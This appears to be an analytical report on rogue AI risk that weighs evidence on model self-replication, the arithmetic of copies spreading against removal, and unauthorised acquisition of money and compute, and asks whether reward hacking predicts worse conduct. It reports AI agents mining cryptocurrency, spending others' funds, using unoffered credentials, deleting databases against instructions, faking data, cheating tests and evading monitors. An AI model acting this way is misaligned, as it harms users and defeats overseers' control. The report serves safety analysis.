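When Palisade let the process continue, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a single prompt to three further machines in under three hours, with each new copy attacking the next target. The four machines were on three continents. This was one successful demonstration, so it doesn't establish a success rate. In separate tests with the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19% on the first target, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. At those rates, a chain of three would succeed about once in 1,000 tries (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06) if every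 copy got only one attempt, but the odds are much better if copies can keep trying.

These rates are upper bounds for the models Palisade tested, because each target had one easy flaw, no active defences, login details within reach and a suitable GPU. Palisade expects the main bottleneck outside a laboratory to be finding servers that are both vulnerable and powerful enough, which the agents did not have to do. Newer models, or even the same models with better supporting software, could exceed these rates.

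Palisade's agents faced one known target at a time. A Toronto-led team instead released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, into a simulated company network of 33 machines. An open model from 2025 controlled the worm. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the agent identified a machine's flaw about 80% of the time, exploited the flaws it identified about 53% of the time, and copied itself after 88% of those exploits. Multiplying these rates gives about 37% for a complete attack.

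The agent had no map of the network and chose its own targets and methods of attack. But the researchers gave it ready-made tools for the copying step, which probably explains why that step went so well, and some outside computing power to begin with. They also planted at least one flaw in every machine and installed no defensive software. Most real networks would offer fewer openings. Many of the copies were also not complete AIs, because a copy on a machine without a GPU had to use the model running on another machine.

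### Television boxes

In October 2026 Anthropic asked whether an AI could do without any data-centre hardware. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes several experiments that news reports tended to merge into one.

In the experiment that made headlines, the researchers themselves spread a 26-billion-parameter Google model over 15 off-brand Android TV boxes costing about $55 each, so it involved no replication. The model ran at 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, so an answer of about 300 words would take around 17 minutes. In a second experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters got AI software working on eight of nine types of hardware.

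Only the third experiment tested the full cycle. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had to find devices on a network of eight emulated Android machines, enter them, install a model and continue from there. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the fifth, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*.

The researchers had left the devices unlocked, so breaking in was trivial. They call the result an upper bound and add that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). GLM-5.2, which was too large to fit on such a device, did the work from its own server and installed a much smaller Llama model on the eight machines. Switching off that server would presumably have ended the outbreak.

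The October experiment didn't test whether an agent could break into a machine and copy itself there, but agents may soon be able to do this. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.2's successor can build working attacks on software by itself. An agent that can do both steps separately could probably combine them against some devices.

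In Palisade's May experiment, a 27-billion-parameter model copied itself. In Anthropic's October experiment, models of up to 30 billion parameters kept making mistakes over the full cycle. Hardware probably explains most of the difference, because Palisade's targets were servers that could run the model comfortably, while Anthropic's stood in for gadgets that could barely run one.

### Replicating without being told to

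There is less evidence on whether models would try to replicate than on whether they can, and it is less consistent. Palisade's paper cites a 2025 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and controlled a cluster of machines. It also reports that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, although models' success rate on its replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

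ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* describes a test in which several coding agents had conflicting jobs on one virtual machine and did not know about each other. Within four hours, they were writing self-replicating malware to attack their rivals. Nobody had asked them to do that, so it counts as grade 3. But the malware was an ordinary program rather than an AI model, and an engineer could have stopped it and the agents by shutting down the virtual machine.

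### When copies multiply

Whether a population of copies survives depends on two rates. Let b be the number of new copies that each running copy makes per day, and r the share of copies that people remove per day. Then:

copies tomorrow = copies today × (1 + b − r)

The number of copies grows only if b is larger than r. If each copy makes an average of 0.25 new ones a day (b = 0.25) and defenders remove 15% of copies a day (r = 0.15), the population grows by 10% a day and doubles in about seven days. If defenders remove 30% a day instead, a population of equally skilled agents shrinks by 5% a day and halves in about two weeks.

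Dividing b by r gives the average number of copies that each copy makes before someone removes it, which is 1.67 in the first case and 0.83 in the second. The number of copies tends to grow if this average is above one, the same threshold epidemiologists use to judge whether an outbreak will spread.

The average growth rate is a less reliable guide when there are few copies. With a constant copying rate of 0.25 and a constant removal rate of 0.15, a line that starts from one copy has a 60% chance of dying out (0.15 ÷ 0.25), because defenders may happen to find the first few copies early. With ten copies at the start, the chance falls to 0.6% (0.6^10). A brief escape by one copy is therefore much less dangerous than the growth rate suggests, provided that somebody reacts before there are ten.

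The experiments measure only part of b, which is the number of attempts a copy makes per day multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. In Palisade's tests, a copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. If a copy made an attempt every 45 minutes and a third of them worked, it could produce about ten more copies a day, as long as it never ran out of easy targets. If it found only one suitable server a week, with the same success rate, b would be less than 0.05, and removing 5% of copies a day would stop the growth. The supply of targets can therefore matter more than the 33% success rate that Palisade measured.

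For household devices, set-up time is the main limit on how fast an AI could spread. Getting a smaller model running took 28 to 51 hours, and a larger one took 71 to 150 hours, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*. If every attempt worked and nobody removed any copies, their number would double every one to two days with the smaller model and every three to six days with the larger. That fits Zhou and Freeman's estimate of a doubling time of days.

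In reality, neither rate would stay constant. The rate b would fall as copies occupy more of the vulnerable machines, and r would probably jump once defenders understand what they are dealing with.

### What ordinary worms can tell us

None of the AI experiments measured r, because nobody was trying to remove the copies. Ordinary malware has a long but patchy record of real outcomes.

Mirai, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) from 2016, infected the same sort of household electronics. *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), a Russian report on Anthropic's study, cites it as a case where internet providers isolated infected networks and 92% of infections were gone in 14 days. At that rate, about 17% of infections disappear each day, so an AI copy would have to make another one every six days to keep the population steady. This is the removal rate during an active clean-up, not for Mirai as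 a whole. Where no provider steps in, devices can stay infected for a long time because their owners don't know about the infection. Kimwolf, a more recent botnet, grew to more than two million devices.

Companies watch their machines more closely, but Palisade's paper cites a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion. If half of all copies are still undetected after ten days, defenders find about 7% of the remaining copies each day, and each copy needs to make only one new copy about every 15 days to keep the total from falling. Defenders may be slower than this estimate, because the median covers only intrusions that somebody eventually found, and defenders still have to remove a copy after finding it.

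Patching, or fixing the flaw that lets a worm in, affects both rates, since it removes future targets and stops a cleaned machine from being infected again. But patching in time is getting harder. Attackers now use AI to work out the flaw from a published fix, and Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* reports that this gives owners less time to install the fix. Google also counted 22 attacks in August 2026 on flaws that had no fix yet, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025. Patching does little for some cheap TV boxes, which are already open to attackers when they leave the factory.

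An AI worm would differ from an ordinary worm in several ways, most of which put the AI at a disadvantage. SQL Slammer, a worm from 2003, was 376 bytes long and infected most of the vulnerable servers on the internet within about ten minutes. The larger Qwen model in Palisade's tests takes up 119 gigabytes, about 300 million times as much. Sending it from a home connection at 20 megabits per second would take 13 hours. An AI worm could download public weights from a website instead, but either way, a very large transfer followed by a chip running at full capacity is easier to notice than a few hundred bytes.

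Slammer could also use nearly any machine it entered, whereas a large model needs a GPU server, and few servers on the internet have suitable GPUs. Consumer devices are plentiful but have little computing power. Zhou and Freeman estimated that a botnet the size of Kimwolf could hold about 133,000 copies of a model, but that together the copies would have at most the computing power of about 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, which would fit in five ordinary AI servers.

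Other differences favour the AI. Mirai's attack methods were prepared in advance for a limited range of devices, so fixing those devices stopped it. An AI can try other methods. In Anthropic's tests, the 9-billion-parameter model succeeded at setting up AI software 45% of the time, and 61% to 84% when earlier copies had left it notes on what worked, so b could rise as the worm spreads. The Toronto-led study's worm could also attack a cleaned machine again, so cleaning a machine without fixing its flaw may not count as removal. Removal rates from ordinary botnets are therefore more likely to overestimate than underestimate how quickly an AI worm would be removed, at least once defenders have used up their standard responses.

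An agent can avoid the size limit by using a model that runs elsewhere. *Personality self-replicators* describes agents that consist of a few text files and send requests to such a model. These agents can copy themselves almost instantly, like an ordinary computer virus, but they need someone to pay for an account with a model provider, and the provider can close that account.

### The dispute over Anthropic's warning

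In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that within a year AI might be able to hijack "the entire internet" with "a persistent botnet". Zhou and Freeman followed up on this claim in a post, where they predicted that small models would match GLM-5.2's performance on the replication tests by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* that getting a small model to work on some cheap televisions didn't amount to a security crisis. He called the post an interesting technical paper with more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration". Other sceptics argued that models are too large to move around efficiently and could not gather enough computing power to operate independently. Zhengxiong Li, a computer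 scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more worried, because there may be no single place to shut down a worm that adapts and depends on no central service.

Martin is right about the TV boxes, since that experiment showed only that the hardware could run a model, very slowly. But the criticism doesn't apply to the GLM-5.2 trials or Palisade's, where the hardware was good and the agents did the copying themselves. The objection about computing power is strong if a swarm of gadgets has to do anything difficult, but weaker if it only has to persist, because growth requires only that b exceed r. Anthropic also has a commercial interest here, as it competes with the makers of the open models it tested. That doesn't make the experiments less valid, but it is a reason to read the forecasts more carefully than the measurements.

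The forecast about small models is an extrapolation that anyone can check within weeks. Amodei's forecast is much bolder. It would require copies to spread faster than active defenders could remove them, for a long time and on real devices, and none of the experiments included those conditions. Zhou and Freeman say that some of their expectations go beyond their results. They write that they expect a world full of agents on all kinds of hardware, "including some that aren't under human control", according to The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic*. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, seems closest to the evidence. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ji accepts that the possibility is worth considering but says that nobody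 yet knows how likely it is.

### Outside the laboratory

As of early December 2026, no public report appears to describe an AI copying itself onto machines outside a controlled experiment. The agents that got into Hugging Face in July ran code on its servers, but nobody has reported that they installed a model there. Their model was running on OpenAI's machines, so OpenAI could stop them by shutting it down.

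The closest case became public in November. Google's security researchers found a server running a system called exploit_agent. The system compared old and new versions of popular web software to work out what had been fixed, then wrote an attack and launched it at sites that had not updated. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that this was the first time the researchers had seen attackers do all of this "without a human in the loop". The server also held data stolen from victims.

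This is real-world evidence for the break-in, the step that Anthropic's October test left out, but not for replication. A person had set the system up, apparently with an interest in French media and education websites, and the published accounts don't mention it copying itself. It relied on several language models, including commercial ones reached over the internet, so the operator or the providers could have cut it off. Google was able to study it because someone had left the server exposed. A replicating AI that didn't leave its server exposed might run for some time before anyone reported it, so the absence of known cases is better evidence against a large outbreak than against a small one.

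## Could an AI obtain money and computing power without permission?

Copies of an AI need computers to run on, and someone has to pay for those computers unless the AI steals them. Resource acquisition, which means getting money, accounts or computing power without permission, may be the easiest step to check. Money and computing power can be measured, so researchers can compare what an agent gains with what it costs to run. Payments and rented servers leave records in bank statements, cloud bills and public cryptocurrency ledgers. An agent can also take five dollars without endangering anyone, so this step can succeed on a small scale long before a catastrophe.

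However, a ledger shows only that money moved, not why or whether a person or an AI moved it. The best-documented cases therefore come from developers, who can match a transaction to the log of the agent that made it.

### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

One such agent is ROME, a coding model that its Chinese developers trained on Alibaba's cloud and described in *Let It Flow* (2025). During training, the cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital coins. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder. But the alerts recurred across several training runs, so the team compared the alert times with the training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code,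 and the team found in the logs that the agent had started the actions that caused it.

The agent diverted GPUs from training to mining, and in one case it opened a remote-access connection to an outside machine. Neither action was in the task instructions or needed to complete the tasks. This is grade 4 evidence because it happened to real systems during training.

This is a slightly odd example of the link, because the agent gained no new machines and only misused ones it was already running on. The developers don't report how much cryptocurrency it mined, whose wallet received it, or in what share of runs this happened.

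The cause is still unclear. The developers call the behaviour an "instrumental" side effect of reinforcement learning (training by reward), which suggests that the agent mined as a means to some other end, but they describe no experiment that would establish this. The agent may instead have imitated something in its training material, or run a program without recognising that it contained a miner. Ruwitch's *Recent AI 'escapes' are a warning* lists the case among signs that some models "seem to covet money", but the developers report no evidence that the agent wanted money or had a use for it. Rerunning the episodes with details changed, as Anthropic did with its own incidents, could help distinguish these explanations.

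### Other people's wallets and accounts

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed seven incidents of misaligned behaviour. In one, a research model spent somebody else's Sepolia ether, a test currency that programmers use to try out software and that has no market value, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Research Model Spent 3rd-Party Test ETH Without Permission* (2026). Jones (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Used Another Wallet’s Sepolia Test Funds*, reports that the model got into the wallet with publicly exposed credentials.

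An OpenAI model was making a routine update to a cryptocurrency trading app when it concluded that it needed funds to finish. Phonandroid's *L’IA d’OpenAI se sert dans un portefeuille crypto, cette nouvelle affaire inquiète* (2026) describes how it checked several hundred wallets before taking any. This happened in June, and OpenAI found it only when it extended its monitoring to old records. OpenAI's explanation is that a model can rely on its own judgement of the likely harm instead of getting the account holder's permission. If that is right, the model might have left real ether alone, because taking it would have done more harm. We can't tell from this incident, because every wallet it could have used for the update held play money.

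The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July also got into a customer's account at Modal Labs, which rents out computing power. OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) reports that Modal's platform itself was not breached. An account like this would give a self-copying AI the computing power it needs, but nobody has reported that the agents used it to run a model.

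Agents seem to take access readily when it is easily available. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline, each with a matched control that lacked only the feature reported as the cause. One was the disputed intrusion into an Australian government statistics portal. Five current models used a sign-in saved in the browser to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 runs, and in none of 30 control runs. This grade 3 evidence shows that ordinary models will use a credential nobody offered them, but it doesn't establish what happened in the original case.

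Cases of overspending are less relevant. InfoQ (2026) traces one costly incident to a single credential that had unrestricted rights to rent cloud machines and no spending limit. The owner did not want the bill but had given the agent permission to spend.

### Finishing a task or saving for later

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, classes the summer's break-ins at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI as "unauthorized resource acquisition", a broad use of the term that includes merely reaching the internet. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) more usefully observes that the agents seemed focused on completing the task at hand and not on any broader goal. Mythos 5's failed search for a way to pay for a phone number fits this description, because Mythos 5 needed the number to register an account for its attack.

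An agent that takes funds to finish a job has no reason to take more once the job is done, whereas one that gathers resources for later use has no natural stopping point and could pay for a growing population of copies. 80,000 Hours suggests that agents may grab computing power because training rewards them for solving problems by whatever means they can find. That motive predicts taking resources to finish a job much better than it predicts stockpiling them.

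| What happened | Did the task call for it? | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model spent another user's test ether | Yes | 4 |
| OpenAI's agents entered a Modal Labs customer account | Apparently, as part of their attempts to pass a test | 4 |
| ROME diverted GPUs to mining | No, and the purpose is unknown | 4 |
| AISI's agents left accounts and instructions for later agents | Yes, but the accounts outlasted the run | 4 |
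| An AI builds up a reserve for its own future use | No | 1 (no clear case) |

The AISI case comes closest to an AI saving resources for later. The later agents were working on the same hacking challenge, so it looks more like passing resources along within one task than stockpiling. An observer who saw only the accounts would have trouble telling the two apart.

### What running a shop can show

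Several experiments have tested whether agents can earn money honestly. In Anthropic's Project Vend, a Claude model called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's office. In the first phase, in 2025, it lost money and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss. In the second phase, which used newer models and better tools, loss-making weeks largely disappeared (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). Much of the improvement came from making the agent follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before it quoted a price.

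Claudius still couldn't pay for anything without a human, and it remained easy to fool. It nearly agreed to an onion contract that US law bans, and it offered a staff member a security guard job below minimum wage. Anthropic suspects that many of these problems come from training models to be helpful, which makes them bargain like a friend who wants to be nice.

Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, has since given an agent a real shop in San Francisco. The agent, Luna, started with $100,000 and had lost $62,000 after about four months, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. If Luna's account covers the $7,500 monthly rent, rent explains nearly half of the loss. The shop was still "losing money fast" in September, according to a headline in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed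 an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported much better early results for Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, but that was after only two weeks, when customers could have been coming just out of curiosity.

Agents make a profit in simulations. In Vending-Bench, an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. Claude Opus 5 won a competition between three models this summer with an average balance of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 a year, but that estimate is for a version without rival machines (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*).

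These tests measure capability but leave out much of what an AI acting alone would need. Humans signed Luna's lease and helped with the permits, and the staff are legally employees of Andon Labs, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). An unauthorised agent would have to open its own accounts and pass identity checks, and people who found out about it would try to shut it down.

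However, an agent that runs a shop badly could still be good at stealing, so Luna's losses don't put an upper limit on what an agent could make from crime. A shop has to buy stock and pay rent before it earns anything, whereas a fraudster keeps whatever the victim sends.

Simulated businesses give some evidence about an AI's willingness to break rules. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 invented a competing quote to pressure a supplier and formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. But the benchmark's instructions tell agents to do whatever it takes to maximise their balance, so Fable 5's lie to the supplier is closer to grade 2 than grade 3.

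### One month's budget

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out when an AI could pay its own way. Its expected income has to be at least the sum of five costs:

income ≥ running the model + outside tools + servers and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts

They give figures for two of these quantities. One low-cost model reportedly runs for about $1 an hour, or $720 over a 30-day month. They also cite a report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. At that rate, it would earn about $857 a month and have about $137 left for the other four costs after paying for the model.

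This makes self-funding look easier than it is. A price of $1 an hour is presumably possible because many customers share the same hardware. The company that runs the hardware can also close the agent's account. To control its own weights, a model has to rent whole GPUs. The table assumes each GPU costs $2.50 an hour, but actual prices vary with the chip and the provider.

| How the model runs | Cost per month | Share covered by $857 |
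|---|---|---|
| Through a cheap shared service | $720 | 119% |
| On one rented GPU | $1,800 | 48% |
| On a server with eight GPUs | $14,400 | 6% |

One GPU is enough for a small model like the one that copied itself in Palisade's experiment, but the most capable open models need a whole server. The blogging income also comes from one good week in 2025. An agent that published huge numbers of posts for months would probably earn less per post.

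Freelance work may be a better source of income now. In April, Qu and colleagues called agents that support themselves a near-term possibility. One obstacle they listed was that the best agent in the original Remote Labor Index study had completed only 2.5% of its real freelance projects to a professional standard. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. At $200 a project, nine paid projects a month would cover the cost of one GPU, and 72 would cover the server. Skill is no longer the main obstacle for the best models, but these models are closed, so an AI would first have to steal their weights. The agent would still have to find clients willing to pay a stranger. It could not easily use a bank, but Qu and colleagues point out that a cryptocurrency wallet needs no proof of identity and some sellers of computing power accept cryptocurrency.

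### Crime as a source of income

METR has long included cybercrime among the ways a self-copying AI might pay for itself. For example, its 2024 analysis of rogue replication supposed that rogue agents took 5% of the market for business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier and tricks a company into sending money. The FBI recorded about $2.8 billion in losses from this fraud in 2024, across some 21,000 complaints. Five per cent of that is $140 million a year, enough to rent about 6,400 GPUs at the price assumed above.

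The average loss was about $130,000, enough to pay for the eight-GPU server for nine months. Fraud could therefore cover the budget much more easily than blogging. Criminals keep less than the victims lose, though, because banks recover some of the money and launderers take a share. Fraudsters also need bank accounts in somebody's name to receive the payments, and an AI can't get those just by writing better emails. Rogue agents would also have to compete with human criminals, many of whom now use AI.

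*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares a rogue AI to North Korea, which has taken billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. Those thefts show how much money a determined thief can get online. But unlike an AI on rented servers, North Korea has people who can turn stolen coins into goods, and a territory where nobody will arrest its hackers.

Stealing the computing power directly avoids most of these problems. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, point out that each new infection costs a worm's operator nothing when the worm runs on stolen machines. All five of the costs in Qu and colleagues' rule would then fall mainly on the victims. An AI that wanted computing power would also do far better to run on the stolen machines than to mine with them and buy more with the proceeds. The security firm Sysdig estimated in 2022 that one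 criminal group had earned about $8,100 from mining while running up about $430,000 in cloud bills for its victims. Such a poor return is another reason to doubt that ROME had a plan.

Criminals have already built an AI agent meant to obtain money and computing power without permission. The security firm Symantec caught it with a decoy AI service and published its findings in October. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) reports that the agent was instructed to run on other people's AI models, steal credentials and install mining software, and could take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* quotes Symantec's view that each compromise was "capable of funding the next". The decoy didn't carry out the agent's commands, and Symantec gives no count of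 real victims, so it is unknown whether the agent ever covered its costs. Because a person wrote its instructions, this is a case of misuse and isn't evidence of what an AI would do unprompted.

Theft gives the victims a reason to look for the thief, and somebody eventually queries the bill for a hijacked server. A customer who pays the rent on time may go unnoticed for years. In the earlier formula for a population of copies, stealing machines raises b, the rate of copying, but probably also raises r, the rate of removal. An AI with an honest income can still be removed. Qu and colleagues note that an agent that covers its own expenses but runs in only one place stops when its host switches it off, however much money it has.

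## Does reward hacking in real use predict the later links?

The agents that took money or accounts in 2026 mostly seem to have been cutting corners to finish a job. The most common shortcut is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task in a way its setter did not intend. Agents tamper with tests, or falsely claim to have finished work, often enough for developers to publish rates. Nobody has comparable figures for later links such as self-exfiltration and resisting shutdown, so it would be very useful if reward hacking predicted them.

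### Deleted databases

The two best-known failures in ordinary use were database deletions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. The agent also made up data to cover the error, according to the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025). Replit later recovered the real data.

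On 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage (OECD, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, 2026). The agent had run into mismatched credentials during a routine task and attempted its own fix, although its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless someone asked for them (Chandler, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, 2026).

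PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, put more of the blame on the systems around the model. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the hosting company let a single command erase the data and its backups without asking for confirmation. In Bouke's terms, the boundary yield was very high, so one bad attempt was enough to delete both.

Neither deletion was strictly reward hacking, because neither improved a score. The data that Replit's agent made up is the closest example. But both agents crossed an explicit limit while trying to get a job done, as also happens in reward hacking. Both cases are grade 5 evidence for the first link, but they don't show how often this happens.

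### Rates from monitoring and from hard tasks

Developers have better figures on frequency. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a rerun of 54,218 tasks that company staff had given to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI kept the earlier conversation fixed and had each of two models produce the next turn, while another AI simulated the replies from outside tools. A monitor then graded the severity of any misaligned behaviour in each turn. Severity 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, and severity 4 is behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan.

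| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Severity 3 | 73 tasks (0.135%) | 34 tasks (0.063%) |
| Severity 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning showed awareness of being tested | 2.8% | 9.6% |

In one of the severity 3 cases, the user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Without asking permission, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. The gap between 73 and 34 is too large to be due to chance. Higher test awareness could explain some of it, but the gap was about as wide among tasks where neither model's reasoning showed such awareness.

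Anthropic reported in September that serious misbehaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, and that the models were trying to complete the user's task. We can't compare this rate with OpenAI's figures, because the two companies used different monitors, thresholds and units (completions for Anthropic, tasks for OpenAI).

Rates are far higher on hard or impossible tasks. Wiblin (2026), in an 80,000 Hours account of METR's work, cites an OpenAI test in which GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for the previous model. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Of the seven models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 reward hacked most often (76.1%) and Kimi K2.5 least often (20.8%). A prompt about valid methods lowered the rate by only about six percentage points on average.

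When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. The test was meant to estimate the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

So a model has no single reward-hacking rate. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, advises against pooling different kinds of reward hacking, such as exploiting visible tests and manipulating the machine that runs them. A forecaster has to choose which rate to use, and depending on the choice, the same model could appear to reward hack almost never or very often.

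### How METR gets from cheating to motive

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, uses this evidence most carefully. METR found that agents inside four AI companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, though not robust ones. When assessing motive, METR gave little weight to propensity benchmarks and staged demonstrations of misalignment, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). It relied more on incidents, including ones that companies had reported to it privately, and on cheating by agents in its own tests.

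On one programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of runs once the task was hard enough. That figure is for one model on one task, but METR found frequent cheating across its hardest tasks. One agent that was supposed to speed up a program disabled the timer instead. Another was supposed to recreate a program from scratch but tried to run the original in the background. Some agents also tried to hide what they had done.

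METR's argument then goes roughly like this. Training rewards agents for appearing to succeed, so they pursue success aggressively. They often have a limited budget of computing power, and more would help them finish, so an agent could have a reason to take some and run more agents on it. In one of METR's examples, Opus 4.6 had to use a particular AI model, but the account it was given had run out of credit. Opus 4.6 noted that the scorer checked only the output, then searched online for a free model and used that instead.

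This is a plausible motive for a small, temporary rogue deployment. In METR's examples, the agents sought resources to complete the task they had been given, so the examples don't support Wiblin's stronger claim that agents can start such a deployment "in pursuit of their own independent goals". METR wrote in June that it knew of no case, except in artificial scenarios, where an agent had done something egregious to get lasting power.

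METR concluded that such deployments would not be robust because of limits on what agents could do. An agent could probably get about as much computing power as its human user, but to survive an investigation it would have to avoid mistakes for weeks, and agents were bad at this kind of planning. METR's researcher inside Anthropic wrote down 32 strategies for subverting the company's monitoring, half of them effective, and Anthropic's best internal models could barely tell which ones were effective. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000 and four days to make as much money as it could, and across four runs it made nothing.

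On opportunity, the researcher disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort. But Anthropic would have caught the plan almost immediately if it had also been monitoring the researcher's planning notes. An AI that had to work out the same plan in writing could be caught the same way.

The companies had some influence over the report. METR let them redact non-public information and withdraw without anyone finding out. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. The findings describe models from early 2026. METR expected robust deployments to become much more plausible within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise late in the year.

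### The argument as premises

METR used cheating to argue for a limited motive. To use it as a measure of the later links requires a stronger argument:

1. Models often reward hack without being told to, and developers can measure how often.
2. Reward hacking comes from a willingness to get a result by any available means, even across known limits. The same willingness would lead a capable enough model to steal its weights, copy itself or resist shutdown.
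3. Anything that strengthens or weakens this willingness therefore changes the reward-hacking rate and the chance of the later links together.

**Conclusion:** developers can use the reward-hacking rate in place of a direct measurement of a model's propensity for the later links.

The first premise is well supported. The second is uncertain, and the third could fail even if the second is true. If reward hacking and the later links have the same cause in today's models, a developer might still find a way to reduce the hacking without changing anything else.

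### What happened when doctors treated a stand-in

Medical researchers have the same problem when the outcome that matters is slow or rare. They measure a surrogate endpoint, an earlier result used in place of that outcome. A cancer trial might check whether the disease has returned after two or three years rather than wait five years to see who is still alive.

The standard warning about relying on surrogate measures is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987. After a heart attack, patients with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors had been prescribing drugs that suppress the irregular beats. CAST tested whether the drugs saved lives. It randomized only patients whose irregular beats, the surrogate measure, had already decreased on the drug.

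Over an average of about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). Irregular beats did predict death, but the drugs had other effects on the heart that killed patients.

The statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate would need in order to avoid this. In the plain version given by *Identification of surrogate endpoints in patients with locoregionally advanced nasopharyngeal carcinoma*, a cancer study, there are four conditions:

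1. The treatment affects the true outcome.
2. The treatment affects the surrogate.
3. The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
4. The surrogate accounts for the whole effect of the treatment on the true outcome.

CAST's surrogate failed the fourth condition, which requires that once you know a patient's surrogate result, also knowing their treatment doesn't help you predict whether they will die. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard". A surrogate can be useful without meeting it, but researchers then need to know how far short it falls.

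For reward hacking, the treatment is a change in how a developer trains a model, the surrogate is the reward-hacking rate, and the true outcome is how often the model attempts a later link, such as self-exfiltration. Developers have changed the reward-hacking rate, so the second condition is met. The first and third can't be checked against field outcomes yet, because there are no recorded attempts at self-exfiltration outside tests. Experiments can still show whether reward hacking and more serious misbehaviour occur together.

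### Evidence for a shared cause

Impossible tasks and persistence seem to produce both reward hacking and the later links. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave five models games in which any cheating could be confirmed automatically, and most models' cheating rates rose steadily with difficulty. When agents kept a memory between games, those that had started cheating tended to continue. The attack on Hugging Face in July began in much the same way, when agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat.

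Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have named their training environments as a source of the problem. Training by reward can increase cheating. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a comparison in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a version of the same model with further training by reward, did so in 13.9%.

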